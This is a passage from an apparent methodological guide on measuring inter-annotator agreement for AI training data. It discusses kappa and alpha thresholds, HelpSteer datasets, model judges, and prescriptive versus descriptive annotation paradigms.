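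Some researchers switch from kappa to Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to lopsided labels. For the 94–1–3–2 table, AC1 is about 0.95 and kappa is 0.26. If a target specifies only "agreement of at least 0.8", a developer could therefore pass or fail the same labels by choosing a different coefficient.

A better remedy is to put more of the rare cases in the test. Krippendorff's rule of thumb, as Artstein and Poesio report it, is that each category should be common enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. Meeting it takes about 4,100 items if 3.5% of the labels are fails, but only 41 if the developer adds over-long responses until 35% are fails. The resulting coefficient describes the enriched sample rather than everyday work, but it shows whether annotators can recognise a violation.

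### Where 0.667 and 0.8 come from

Researchers often compare their coefficient with two numbers, 0.667 and 0.8. Both come from Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 to a remark that correlations between hand-coded variables in that field tended to be insignificant when the variables' reliability was below 0.8. Krippendorff added the condition that the disagreements should be random noise. He allowed tentative conclusions between about 0.67 and 0.8, and Artstein and Poesio describe his wording on the lower boundary as "highly tentative and cautious". Carletta's influential 1996 paper brought both numbers into computational linguistics, where many people came to treat 0.8 as a guarantee of quality.

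Krippendorff became stricter. In 2004 he called 0.8 "a pretty low standard", and according to *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) he later said that 0.9 would be better. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of a software manual, summarises his 2019 advice as aiming for 1, rejecting anything below 0.667, and accepting 0.8 in most cases.

Other fields use more lenient conventions. On the scale Landis and Koch published in 1977, any kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", so a value of 0.65 qualifies even though it is unacceptable by Krippendorff's standard. The two annotators with a kappa of 0.78 would also have substantial agreement on this scale, although their task was to count to 80. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* describes all these boundaries as arbitrary and without theoretical foundation.

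The 0.8 rule also comes from content analysis, where researchers wanted to correlate variables, whereas AI developers use data to train models. Reidsma and Carletta tested what difference this makes. They simulated 3,000 items whose correct labels they knew, corrupted the labels in the way a human annotator might, and trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items. They then tested the network on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted and the correct labels.

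When the simulated annotator made random mistakes, they had little effect on what the network learned. Even at very low kappas, the network was more accurate than its score on the corrupted test labels indicated. When the annotator overused one label, the network learned the same bias that was in the test labels, so at low kappas its performance looked better than it was. If the real pattern in the data was weak, performance could be overestimated in this way even with a kappa above 0.8. Random mistakes that lower kappa to 0.6 may therefore do less damage than a systematic bias that leaves it at 0.8.

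Any measured coefficient is also uncertain. Hayes and Krippendorff test alpha against the required minimum. They consider it irrelevant that a coefficient is significantly better than chance, as researchers sometimes report, because nobody would want data that were merely better than chance. In the newspaper example, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 0.81. The probability that the true value was below 0.7 was about 1%, and the probability that it was below 0.8 was about 95%. For the word-limit example, a standard approximation gives an interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.91, which runs from unacceptable to very good by Krippendorff's standards, so a hundred items are too few to determine whether agreement is acceptable.

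### High agreement can be wrong, and low agreement can be noise

Annotators can agree perfectly while making the same mistake. A panel might accept Sydney as Australia's capital, for example, and two annotators who rely on the same faulty word counter can reach an alpha of 1 even though some of their labels are wrong.

How a team works can also inflate agreement. Krippendorff's *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* warns against choosing annotators who know each other well, letting them discuss what the instructions mean, or settling uncertainties by consensus. The annotators then agree because of what they said to each other, and a new team with only the written specification might not reproduce their labels. James adds that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and may raise agreement for the wrong reasons.

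Low agreement is just as ambiguous. Suppose two panels of ten annotators see the same 100 pairs of messages to landlords. Each pair has one friendly message and one formal message, with the formal one first in half of the pairs, and each annotator chooses the first or the second. In one panel, five people always choose the formal message and five always choose the friendly one. In the other, all ten choose by tossing a coin.

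| | Two firm camps | Ten coin-tossers |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha across all ten | −0.11 | about 0 |
| Same answer when asked again | 100% | about 50% |
| Alpha within each group of five | 1 | about 0 |

The coin-tossers have a slightly higher overall alpha than the people with settled views. The two panels look completely different in the other rows, which the usual coefficient leaves out.

### Targets for convergent criteria

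A convergent criterion needs both a minimum level of agreement between annotators and a minimum accuracy on items whose answers the developer already knows. The agreement requirement detects unclear rules and careless work, and the accuracy requirement detects mistakes that annotators share.

An alpha of 0.8 is a reasonable starting minimum, mainly because nobody has a better-founded number. Annotators should score much higher than that when counting words, though even careful experts may score lower on a difficult medical question. James cites a proposal to replace universal cut-offs with benchmarks from repeated annotation, and a developer can do something similar by having a few careful annotators label a pilot sample and measuring their agreement. The minimum should also be higher where a wrong label would do more harm.

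The target should apply to the lower end of the agreement coefficient's confidence interval. If two annotators reach a coefficient of 0.85 on a criterion with about as many passes as the word-limit example, they need to have labelled about 330 items for the developer to be 95% confident that the true value is above 0.8.

The developer has to measure agreement on independent labels, before adjudicating any disagreements or discarding contested items as the NVIDIA team did.

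For the second requirement, the developer mixes some items with known answers into the normal work. Krippendorff ranks accuracy against a trusted standard as stronger evidence than agreement between annotators, but he notes that such standards are rarely available. A small set of known answers is enough for a check, provided it contains plenty of violations. If 5% of responses are too long, an annotator who passes everything is 95% accurate, so the target should set separate minimums for catching violations and for passing acceptable responses. The estimates will still be rough. For example, an annotator who catches 18 of 20 planted violations has a measured rate of 90%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

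Experts' overall preferences can't replace known answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons of models' medical answers, made by more than 736 clinicians who also rated the answers for accuracy. The model with the highest preference score received a failing accuracy rating 18.4% of the time, against 3.3% for the model in third place. The models didn't all answer the same questions, so these figures don't show which one is safer, but they show that a model can have a high preference score and still make many factual errors.

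If agreement on a criterion falls below its floor, the developer should look at how annotators disagree before replacing any of them. Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the items that two annotators labeled differently and checking whether one annotator's labels predict the other's. If they do, the disagreement has a pattern, which may come from an annotator's habit or a gap in the specification. If they don't, there may still be a pattern that the sample is too small to reveal.

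### Targets for variable criteria

A minimum level of agreement makes sense when one annotator could replace another without changing the labels, and Krippendorff requires annotators to be replaceable in this way. They aren't replaceable on a variable criterion such as tone, where the labels should change if three people who like friendly messages replace three who like formal ones. A developer who insisted on an alpha of 0.8 for tone could reach it by removing the annotators in the minority, dropping the contested messages, or inventing a rule about formality, but each of these would destroy the information the criterion is meant to collect.

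The developer can still demand good data, though, using three other requirements.

**Repeat consistency** means that the same annotator usually gives the same answer to the same item on a later occasion. Krippendorff calls this stability and considers it weaker evidence than agreement between annotators, because a person can repeat a misreading. For a variable criterion, however, it distinguishes annotators who have a view from those who are guessing. It needs the same correction for chance as any other agreement figure, because an annotator who finds 95% of messages suitable would repeat about 90% of her answers by chance alone. The target should be below 100%, since people sometimes reconsider and even careful annotators sometimes contradict themselves.

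**Agreement within groups, where the developer expects groups to differ.** A developer who expects people used to Japanese business letters to judge the Osaka messages differently can calculate alpha separately for people with and without that experience. If the developer is right, agreement should be higher within the groups than across the whole panel, by more than sampling error would explain. It doesn't need to be perfect, because people who share a background still have different tastes. The developer must define the groups before looking at the labels, because sorting annotators by their answers would produce agreement within groups even if everyone answered at random.

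**A stable label distribution.** If the dataset records that 60% of annotators preferred the friendly message, a second panel recruited in the same way should give a similar figure. How similar depends mostly on the overlap, the number of annotators who judge each item. The standard error of a share p with n annotators is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

It is largest for an even split, where p = 0.5:

| Annotators | Standard error | Chance that an even split looks like 75% or more for one side |
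|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 11% |
| 50 | 0.07 | under 0.1% |

Even a unanimous result from four annotators is weak evidence of wider agreement, because if the population is evenly divided, all four will still agree on one item in eight. The standard error formula misses this uncertainty because it gives zero whenever everyone in the sample agrees. With 50 annotators, an observed 50:50 split is compatible with a true share anywhere between about 36% and 64%. Halving the error takes four times as many annotators, so a developer who has to limit costs should first decide how precise the share needs to be. For instance, a standard error of 0.10 at a 50:50 split takes 25 annotators.

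Often the developer only needs to know how people divide over formality in general, not the precise share for every message. Averaging over hundreds of messages helps with that, but if the same ten people judge 500 messages, the 5,000 labels still reflect only ten people's tastes. The formula also assumes that the annotators are a random sample of the people whose views matter. Fifty colleagues from one office could give a precise estimate only of that office's taste.

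These requirements have no traditional thresholds. James recommends reporting how widely labels are spread and whether subgroups differ, but doesn't say what values to accept. He also mentions "k-rater reliability", which measures how well the combined judgements of one panel of annotators would agree with those of a second panel. This suits a variable criterion better than ordinary alpha, which measures agreement between individual annotators.

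### Why not require low agreement?

It would be a mistake to cap agreement on tone, for example at an alpha of 0.4, just because competent people differ on it. Annotators may differ on a variable criterion, but on many items they won't. Nearly everyone will find an insulting message to a landlord unsuitable, and that agreement is worth recording. To meet a cap, the developer would have to remove such items or recruit people who disagree for the sake of it.

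A cap is also easy to meet with bad data. Annotators who label by coin toss would meet it, as would annotators who haven't read the messages or who each understand the question differently. Because of the rare-label effect, a developer could also meet it with annotators who agree 95% of the time, by choosing items that almost all deserve the same label.

The developer should still calculate and publish alpha for a variable criterion, because a sudden change may mean something has gone wrong. But the developer should not accept or reject the labels because alpha is high or low. Suppose the question "Is the tone suitable?" gets an alpha of 0.3, partly because some annotators imagine the landlord as a stranger and others as a friend. The developer adds a sentence saying that the two have never met, and alpha rises to 0.5. The new question is better, but a cap of 0.4 on alpha would force the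 developer to go back to the old one.

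## How much annotators agree on different kinds of criteria

One would expect annotators to agree more about facts than about style. Testing this requires separate agreement figures for each criterion, with the same people judging the same responses.

### Five attributes in HelpSteer2

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the dataset that NVIDIA released before HelpSteer3-Preference, has such figures. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes. At least three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The finished dataset has 10,681 prompts with two responses each.

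The team measured agreement with a quadratic-weighted kappa on the first ratings, again after improving the process, and again after a final round of filtering. The last two columns describe the scores in the finished dataset.

| Attribute | First ratings | After improvements | After final filter | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 2.87 | 1.27 |
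| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 2.96 | 1.27 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 3.64 | 0.65 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 2.00 | 0.76 |

At every stage, annotators agreed more on correctness than on coherence, complexity or verbosity, as the premise implies. But the first kappa for correctness was 0.472, far below even Krippendorff's lower limit of 0.667. Ordinary annotators working from a written specification were far from agreeing on whether a response was correct, even though facts largely determine the answer.

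Agreement on helpfulness was almost the same as on correctness, although helpfulness sounds like the most subjective of the five attributes. Scores for the two have a correlation of 0.94, so annotators gave nearly the same rating for both.

HelpSteer2's five attributes do not include tone. Its verbosity and complexity scales measure how wordy or complex a response is, and an annotator can rate a response as wordy without disliking it. HelpSteer2 therefore compares judgements of fact with descriptions of style, and it provides little evidence about how much annotators agree on matters of taste.

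Coherence has the lowest kappa in the first ratings, partly because of the rare-label effect. Nearly all the responses were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4.

The same effect bears on the other attributes. If annotators use a scale in roughly the same way, quadratic-weighted kappa is approximately

kappa = 1 − D/(2 × variance)

where D is the average squared difference between two annotators' ratings of the same response, and the variance describes how much ratings differ across the dataset. Working backwards from the final figures for correctness gives D = (1 − 0.793) × 2 × 1.27² = 0.67, so two annotators typically differed by about 0.8 points. The same calculation gives about 0.7 points for coherence, complexity and verbosity. The published standard deviations probably describe averaged ratings, which vary less than individual ones, and allowing for that puts all four attributes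 somewhere between 0.8 and 1 point.

By this rough estimate, annotators disagreed by about as much on correctness as on verbosity. Kappa is higher for correctness because the responses varied more in correctness, so disagreements of that size obscured less of the difference between good and bad responses. A point of correctness may not be equivalent to a point of verbosity, so the estimate doesn't prove that people agree equally on the two, but the higher kappa doesn't prove that they agree more on correctness.

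### What selection does to the figures

Kappa for correctness rose from 0.472 to 0.715 between the first and second stages, but these figures don't show how much of the increase came from better instructions. Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines, explaining, for example, whether coherence should take earlier turns of the conversation into account and how to rate helpfulness when the prompt was unclear. They also used up to five annotators per response and kept only the three who agreed most. The company managing the annotators reviewed each annotation at least twice and removed the work of people who consistently disagreed with others.

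Keeping only the three most similar answers can raise measured agreement a lot. If five people answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, at least three will give the same answer to each question, so the three answers kept are always unanimous and kappa is 1. The effect is weaker on a five-point scale, but it still raises agreement.

In the final filter, the team dropped a prompt if annotators' helpfulness ratings for either response still differed by more than two points, which removed about 10% of the samples. Across all stages, the team and its contractor excluded about half of all annotations.

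The final filter looked only at helpfulness, and it affected the other attributes in proportion to how closely they track helpfulness:

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness | Rise in kappa from the final filter |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.94 | 0.078 |
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.041 |
| Complexity | 0.18 | 0.011 |
| Verbosity | 0.06 | 0.012 |

Selection therefore widened the gap in agreement between factual and stylistic criteria. Kappa for correctness was 0.13 higher than for verbosity in the first ratings and 0.245 higher in the finished dataset. The gap between correctness and complexity doubled, from 0.18 to 0.37. Quoting only the final column would overstate the difference by a factor of about two.

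The team filtered the annotations to give the reward model less contradictory data, and chose the two-point threshold as a compromise between removing noise and keeping data. A reward model trained on the result scored 88.8% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two responses. The same base model scored 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response, though the two datasets also had different prompts and responses. So heavily filtered labels can be good training data even though they are poor evidence of how much people agree.

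### What a kappa of 0.89 means

HelpSteer3-Preference also removes some labels, and its kappa of 0.890 measures agreement on those that remain. The kappa covers only one question, which of two responses is better overall, so it can't show whether annotators agreed more about facts than about style.

Wang and colleagues break the figure down by subject. Kappa was 0.896 for general prompts, 0.894 for science and mathematics, 0.897 for programming and 0.857 for prompts in languages other than English. The science and programming figures are practically identical to the general one, which suggests that factual subject matter doesn't make people agree more, though filtering may have hidden a difference.

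The lower multilingual figure doesn't necessarily mean that those annotators disagreed more. They gave fewer strong verdicts, so their ratings varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.70 compared with 2.04 for general prompts. The calculation used above for HelpSteer2 gives a typical difference between annotators of about 0.9 points in both groups. The NVIDIA team suggests that the company supplying the other annotators may have trained them, deliberately or not, to make stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the responses differed less in quality. Either could affect kappa without changing how often annotators disagree about a response.

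The weighting also hides some disagreements about direction. If one annotator rates Response 1 slightly better (−1) and another rates Response 2 slightly better (+1), they disagree about which response is better, which is all a Bradley-Terry model uses. Yet their penalty is only 4, compared with 36 for two ratings at opposite ends of the scale. A pair of responses rated −1, +1 and +1 passes the filter, but its average rounds to zero, and the team excludes such ties when training its reward models.

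A kappa of 0.89 means that the retained ratings are highly consistent with one another, which is useful to know before training on them, but not that two new annotators given the same specification would agree at that level. Estimating how much new annotators would agree requires a kappa calculated from all the independent ratings, including those the filter removed for disagreeing with the majority.

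### Research plans and assigned personas

Some newer work reports agreement for each criterion, but often one or both annotators are language models. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used three models to grade research plans written by AI systems. The test sets included 685 research goals from machine-learning papers and 1,496 from recent preprints in other fields. Each goal had ten rubric items, and for every item, a model had to identify which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan violated.

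The model judges agreed most on whether the plan met the stated requirement, with kappas of 0.57 to 0.63. They agreed less on whether its rationale was well justified and whether it overlooked any flaws, with kappas of about 0.20 to 0.35. This fits the premise, but it shows only that models apply some guidelines more consistently than others. Models trained on similar text may also share standards that people don't.

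The team also recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare pairs of plans for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal. Across the model judges, raw agreement with the experts' majority was 78–84% on which plan better addressed the requirements, but only 50–66% on which was clearer to execute. Goel and colleagues take this as a sign that agreement is higher on more objective criteria.

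Correcting for chance mostly removes that pattern. One plan in each pair came from the team's trained model, and experts preferred it 77% of the time for meeting requirements but only 44% for clarity. A judge that usually favors the trained model will therefore match the experts more often on requirements, even if it can't identify the cases where they prefer the other plan. Kappa for OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking was 0.33 on both criteria. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro it was higher on requirements (0.26 against 0.09), and for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 it was higher on clarity (0.22 against −0.09). With only 100 goals, differences of this size may be due to chance.

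The experts and the model judges also disagreed about whether a plan satisfied each item on its rubric, which should have been checkable. The judges agreed with the experts 89–98% of the time when the experts marked an item as violated, but only 22–49% of the time when they marked it as satisfied. The experts tended to accept a plan that addressed the item imperfectly, whereas the judges applied a stricter standard. Kappa was between 0.10 and 0.25, probably in large part because the experts and the judges interpreted "satisfied" differently.

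In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, a study of style, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a user tells a chatbot to answer as, say, a cardiologist or a data scientist. Three people independently applied yes-or-no checklists to 100 pairs of responses, and the team compared each person's answers with a model judge's, across 2,443 checklist judgements in all.

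| What the checklist covered | Kappa between each person and the model |
|---|---|
| Adopting the assigned persona's perspective | 0.77–0.83 |
| Expert depth | 0.76–0.78 |
| Complete, usable procedure | 0.73–0.78 |
| Correct claims about the subject | 0.69–0.80 |
| No unsupported specifics | 0.49–0.63 |
| Keeping to earlier decisions about the task | 0.43–0.57 |
| Suitable register and genre | 0.36–0.54 |
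| Consistent style across turns | 0.06–0.51 |

The bottom two rows are stylistic criteria, which fits the premise. Ji and colleagues report that human annotators also agreed poorly with one another on these criteria, so the model wasn't the only source of disagreement. Across all eight rows, kappa between human annotators was 0.619, close to the 0.60–0.70 between humans and the model.

But the criterion in the top row, whether a response adopted the assigned persona, is stylistic too, and annotators agreed on it at least as well as on whether the response's claims were correct. The team suggests that the persona gave annotators a shared reference point. To judge whether the register was suitable, annotators had to rely more on their own sense of what suits the task and the audience.

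By contrast, annotators disagreed about unsupported specifics, such as invented statistics or citations, even though this criterion sounds factual. They did not look anything up, but judged whether the prompt or conversation gave enough support for a detail, and they disagreed mainly about how much support was enough.

### Correctness in agent tasks

Agreement on correctness can be very high when items come with explicit rules. Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that generates tasks for AI agents, such as changing or cancelling an airline booking under the airline's refund policy. Two annotators checked whether 58 airline and retail tasks and 79 tasks for an in-car assistant were correct. Their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1, was 0.79 for airline tasks, 1.00 for retail tasks and 0.96 for the in-car assistant tasks.

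These figures aren't comparable with the kappas above. The annotators judged 87.5%, 100% and 90.5% of the tasks correct, and AC1 stays high when labels are this lopsided. For retail, kappa can't be calculated, because chance agreement is 100% when both annotators pass every task. The tasks had also passed an automatic check in which software replayed the proposed solution and compared the outcomes. That check would have removed many doubtful cases before the annotators saw them.

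### When naturalness beats factual accuracy

An apparent counterexample to the premise comes from Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, which describes software for grading responses with rubrics. They had a language model write 100 chatbot conversations, with a reference label for each of six criteria. A second annotation pass then covered 50 of the conversations without access to those labels. Agreement between the two sets was as follows:

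| Criterion | Scale | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | four levels | 0.870 |
| Satisfaction | four levels | 0.781 |
| Helpfulness | four levels | 0.777 |
| Factual accuracy | yes or no | 0.622 |
| Specificity | four levels | 0.565 |
| Length | too brief, too verbose or just right | 0.506 |

Naturalness has a much higher kappa than factual accuracy, even though it is a matter of style. The two kappas are not directly comparable, however, because the four-level criteria use quadratic weighting, which counts small disagreements less than large ones, while every disagreement on the yes-or-no accuracy question counts in full.

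In a separate test on all 100 conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch compared the reference labels with those of a model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, and published the full table of answers. The weighted kappa was again higher for naturalness (0.72) than for factual accuracy (0.64). Recalculating the naturalness kappa from that table without partial credit gives 0.40. Merging the four naturalness levels into "natural" and "not natural", so that both criteria are yes-or-no questions, gives 0.67, about the same as accuracy. Either criterion can therefore have the higher kappa, or the two can be nearly equal, depending on the scale and weights.

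The second annotation pass also covered only 50 conversations. If about 28% of them contained factual errors, as in the full set, the 95% interval around 0.622 runs from roughly 0.4 to nearly 0.9. The conversations were artificial and deliberately ranged from robotic to very natural. Real responses from a good chatbot would mostly score near the top, as they did for coherence in HelpSteer2, and kappa would probably fall. Rao and Callison-Burch describe the second pass as a check on how stable their labels are, and warn against treating it as an estimate of how well people agree.

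Even so, the example shows that judging factual accuracy doesn't guarantee high agreement. Many of the disagreements were about omissions, which were marked as factual errors in one set of labels but not in the other. A sentence in the specification could settle whether omissions count as factual errors.

The same researchers had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each give 2,793 yes-or-no verdicts on research reports. The models disagreed on 21.5% of verdicts overall and on 27.9% of those about critical analysis. But the rate was highest, at 36.7%, for criteria involving quantities, and among the lowest, at 14.3%, for criteria about depth. These two groups contained only 30 and 84 verdicts, and the researchers sorted the criteria by keyword, so the exact ranking of the groups means little. In 75% of the disagreements, Gemini accepted what Claude rejected, which suggests that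 the two models often differed in how strict they were.

### How far the premise holds

Annotators seem to agree more on facts than on style, but the tendency is loose. The best evidence among these works is the first column of the HelpSteer2 table, where kappa was 0.47 for correctness and 0.17 to 0.34 for the three style attributes. Part of that difference comes from how much the responses varied. In the newer work, agreement varies as much among factual criteria, and among stylistic ones, as it does between the two kinds.

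Agreement seems to depend at least as much on whether annotators compare the response with the same explicit standard. An assigned persona provides one for a stylistic criterion, but annotators judging "no unsupported specifics" lack one unless the specification states what counts as support. This is an interpretation of a few uneven studies, none of which tested it by changing only the standard.

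Work on checking AI agents supports the same conclusion. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a model-based system to judge whether an agent had completed a web task. Users can disagree about what counts as success, even though the question sounds factual. If someone asks for a restaurant booking through Resy and the agent books the same table through OpenTable, some users would be satisfied and others wouldn't. The team wrote rules for such cases, instructing the system to focus on the user's main intention and to forgive small deviations, but not unrequested purchases.

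The system's kappa with human labels rose from near zero to about 0.7 over 32 rounds of development, while the question of whether the agent had succeeded stayed the same. Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of the gain to better rubrics. For example, they removed requirements the user had never stated and separated criteria that penalized the same mistake twice.

A developer therefore can't predict agreement from whether a criterion is labeled "factual" or "stylistic", and should measure it in a pilot. To compare agreement on accuracy and tone fairly, the developer should have the same people judge the same responses on both, using the same scale and agreement coefficient. The responses should also vary about as much in tone as in accuracy. If agreement is still lower on accuracy, the developer should first check whether annotators were told what counts as an error.

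## Asking for a rule or asking for an opinion

An annotator asked whether a message is "too informal" can apply the specification's standard or report her own impression. If nobody tells her which to do, she has to guess, and her colleagues may guess differently.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that dataset builders should decide before annotation starts whether to ask annotators for a rule or an opinion. Under their *prescriptive* paradigm, annotators apply one belief written in the guidelines, whatever they think of it. Under the *descriptive* paradigm, they give their own views, and the dataset works like a detailed survey. A social media company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive labels to train its moderation model, while a researcher studying how people's ideas of hateful speech differ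 needs descriptive ones. Builders who don't choose a paradigm get labels that neither capture the range of opinion nor encode a single standard.

### Strengths and difficulties of each

Prescriptive annotation makes quality control fairly straightforward. When two annotators disagree, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate, and the developer can fix either problem. The guidelines also show which belief the developer chose, so outsiders can dispute it.

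But guidelines are hard to write and never cover every case. Röttger and colleagues note that Facebook's moderators used a set that ran to 300 pages, and that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Annotators need training and time to apply guidelines. Their own views also influence their labels, and earlier work on racial bias in hate-speech labels found that targeted instructions reduced the bias without eliminating it.

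Descriptive annotation shows which items people disagree about and who disagrees. In one study that Röttger and colleagues cite, people in eight countries differed widely on how harmful sexually explicit language is, but people in all eight considered support for mass murder very harmful. A developer can also train a model on the individual labels, or on their distribution, instead of on a single label for each item.

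Asking annotators for their opinions raises difficulties similar to those of running a survey. The developer has to decide whose views the data should represent, then recruit dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. One dataset reached 641 annotators, but for only 15 examples. Because there is no correct label to check against, the developer can't easily tell whether a surprising answer is a sincere belief or a mistake. Most training methods also use one label per item, so developers are tempted to take a majority vote, which discards the range of opinions they paid to collect.

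### The hate-speech experiment

Röttger and colleagues compared the paradigms on 200 Twitter posts from an older hate-speech dataset. They picked only posts on which the original three annotators had split two to one, half of them with a majority for "hateful". They then recruited 60 people in the UK through an online marketplace for small jobs and formed three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. All three groups labeled the same posts in the same order, with different instructions:

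| Group | Question | Further guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Give your own opinion and ignore what others might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines, and a request to set personal feelings aside | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

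Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators. The rare-label effect can't explain the gap, because the labels were about equally lopsided in both groups. The published figures imply that roughly 80% of labels in the descriptive group and 83% in the prescriptive group fell into the more common category.

The main lesson for specification writers comes from the control group, whose members got a question that sounded like a rule and a definition saying that the post had to be abusive and aimed at a protected group or its members. They agreed with each other no more than the people who reported their feelings did, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided them. Röttger and colleagues conclude that annotators with so little guidance tend to fall back on their own views. A criterion that says only "the tone must be professional" is therefore worded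 as a rule but will probably collect annotators' opinions.

In the experiment, the prescriptive group received both the long guidelines and the request to set feelings aside, and the control group received neither, so the guidelines may not be the only cause of the higher agreement. The team measured agreement but not how often the labels matched what the guideline writers intended.

There is little follow-up evidence. In a master's thesis, *Trigger Warnings in Fanfiction*, Heineking (2024) found that a prescriptive prompt raised agreement on whether passages of fan fiction needed a warning about abuse. But the annotators were simulated by a language model answering as people from different backgrounds. Part of the increase also came from asking about a specific category, such as emotional abuse, which raised agreement even when the prompt asked for an opinion.

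### Choosing for each criterion

Röttger and colleagues ask dataset builders to choose one paradigm for the whole dataset. That works for hate speech, where annotators answer one question. The message to the landlord in Osaka raises several, and a developer can choose separately for each:

| Criterion | Kind of instruction | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Moving date | Prescriptive | "Does the message give 31 March as the moving date? Answer from the text alone. If it gives two different dates, answer no." |
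| Length | Prescriptive | "Is the message at most 80 words long? Count the greeting and the signature. Answer no at 81 words, even if the limit seems silly to you." |
| Tone | Descriptive | "Suppose you rented this flat and had never met the landlord. Would you be comfortable sending this message? Give your own reaction and don't guess what others would say." |
| House style | Prescriptive | "Our style for messages to strangers is to greet them by surname, write full sentences and avoid exclamation marks. Does the message follow it? Ignore whether you like the result." |

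The last two questions concern the same quality of the same message, but one person can give opposite answers to them. An annotator might say that friendly message A breaks the house style and that she would happily send it, and both labels would be right. The developer has to decide which answer it wants, or collect both.

Choosing between a rule and an opinion for each criterion affects the number of annotators needed as well as the wording. Two careful readers are enough to check a date, but by the earlier calculation, estimating an even split over tone with a standard error of 0.10 requires 25 annotators. For 1,000 messages, using 25 annotators for each of date, length and tone would take 75,000 judgements. Using two each for date and length, and 25 for tone, would take 29,000.

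Annotator screening has to differ too. When OpenAI chose annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time (Coyne, 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*). This suited the project's purpose, because the researchers said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. But if a developer applied the same rule to the descriptive question about tone, it would select people who share its taste and wrongly report that the public likes its style.

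The question "Which response is better overall?" doesn't clearly ask for either a rule or an opinion, so annotators can combine rules and tastes in any proportion. Coyne finds the same problem in InstructGPT's instruction to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". It doesn't tell annotators whether to apply company policy, their own standards or their community's, and Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain the low agreement in many preference datasets. A developer who splits the other criteria but trains only on the overall comparison will therefore lose most of the benefit.

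### The argument for splitting

Coyne makes the closest published case for separating criteria. He distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' own judgements to new cases, supply evidence about a fact or about what some community thinks, or exercise authority as a representative sample of the public whose decisions bind the developer. He too would use agreement coefficients only where annotators are tracking a fact or the designers' wishes. He recommends dividing annotation into dimensions, each with its own annotators, instructions, checks and way of combining answers.

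The case for dividing a specification into convergent and variable criteria can take a similar form:

1. Criteria differ in whether a disagreement between informed annotators means that one of them is wrong.
2. A single agreement target for all criteria either discards valid views or tolerates mistakes.
3. Annotators can switch between applying a rule and giving an opinion.
4. Somebody can legitimately decide which criteria are which.

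If all four are true, a developer should split the specification. Each of them has its critics.

### Disagreement and error

Perspectivists doubt the first premise. Perspectivism is an approach to machine learning that preserves annotators' differing points of view. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) sets out its founding ideas. In the weak form, researchers collect many opinions on each item but may then reduce them to one label. In the strong form, they keep every label through training and evaluation.

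Basile and colleagues want to apply this to medicine as well as to hate speech. They cite kappas of 0.25 for grading slides of ovarian cancer and 0.29 for detecting ischemia, a shortage of blood supply, from recordings of brain activity. They call full objectivity "a mirage" and prefer to place tasks on a spectrum according to how far observers agree. Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024) class perspectivist annotation as descriptive. In *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, they surveyed 37 works and found systematic disagreement in seemingly objective tasks too, such as deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses.

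These findings are a good reason to distrust a single expert's label, but they don't refute the premise. If two neurologists read the same recording and only one reports ischemia, they can't both be right about the patient, though a developer might keep both answers as a measure of uncertainty. Basile and colleagues themselves expect some divergent labels to come from error, inattention or negligence, and they list separating these from subjectivity as an open problem, which only makes sense if there is a difference between them.

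In practice the two sides can agree on much of this. A developer can keep every annotator's original answer about the moving date, even after adjudication, because the answers show which cases are difficult and which annotators need more training. But if three out of ten annotators miss a wrong date, the model shouldn't learn that the date is 30% acceptable.

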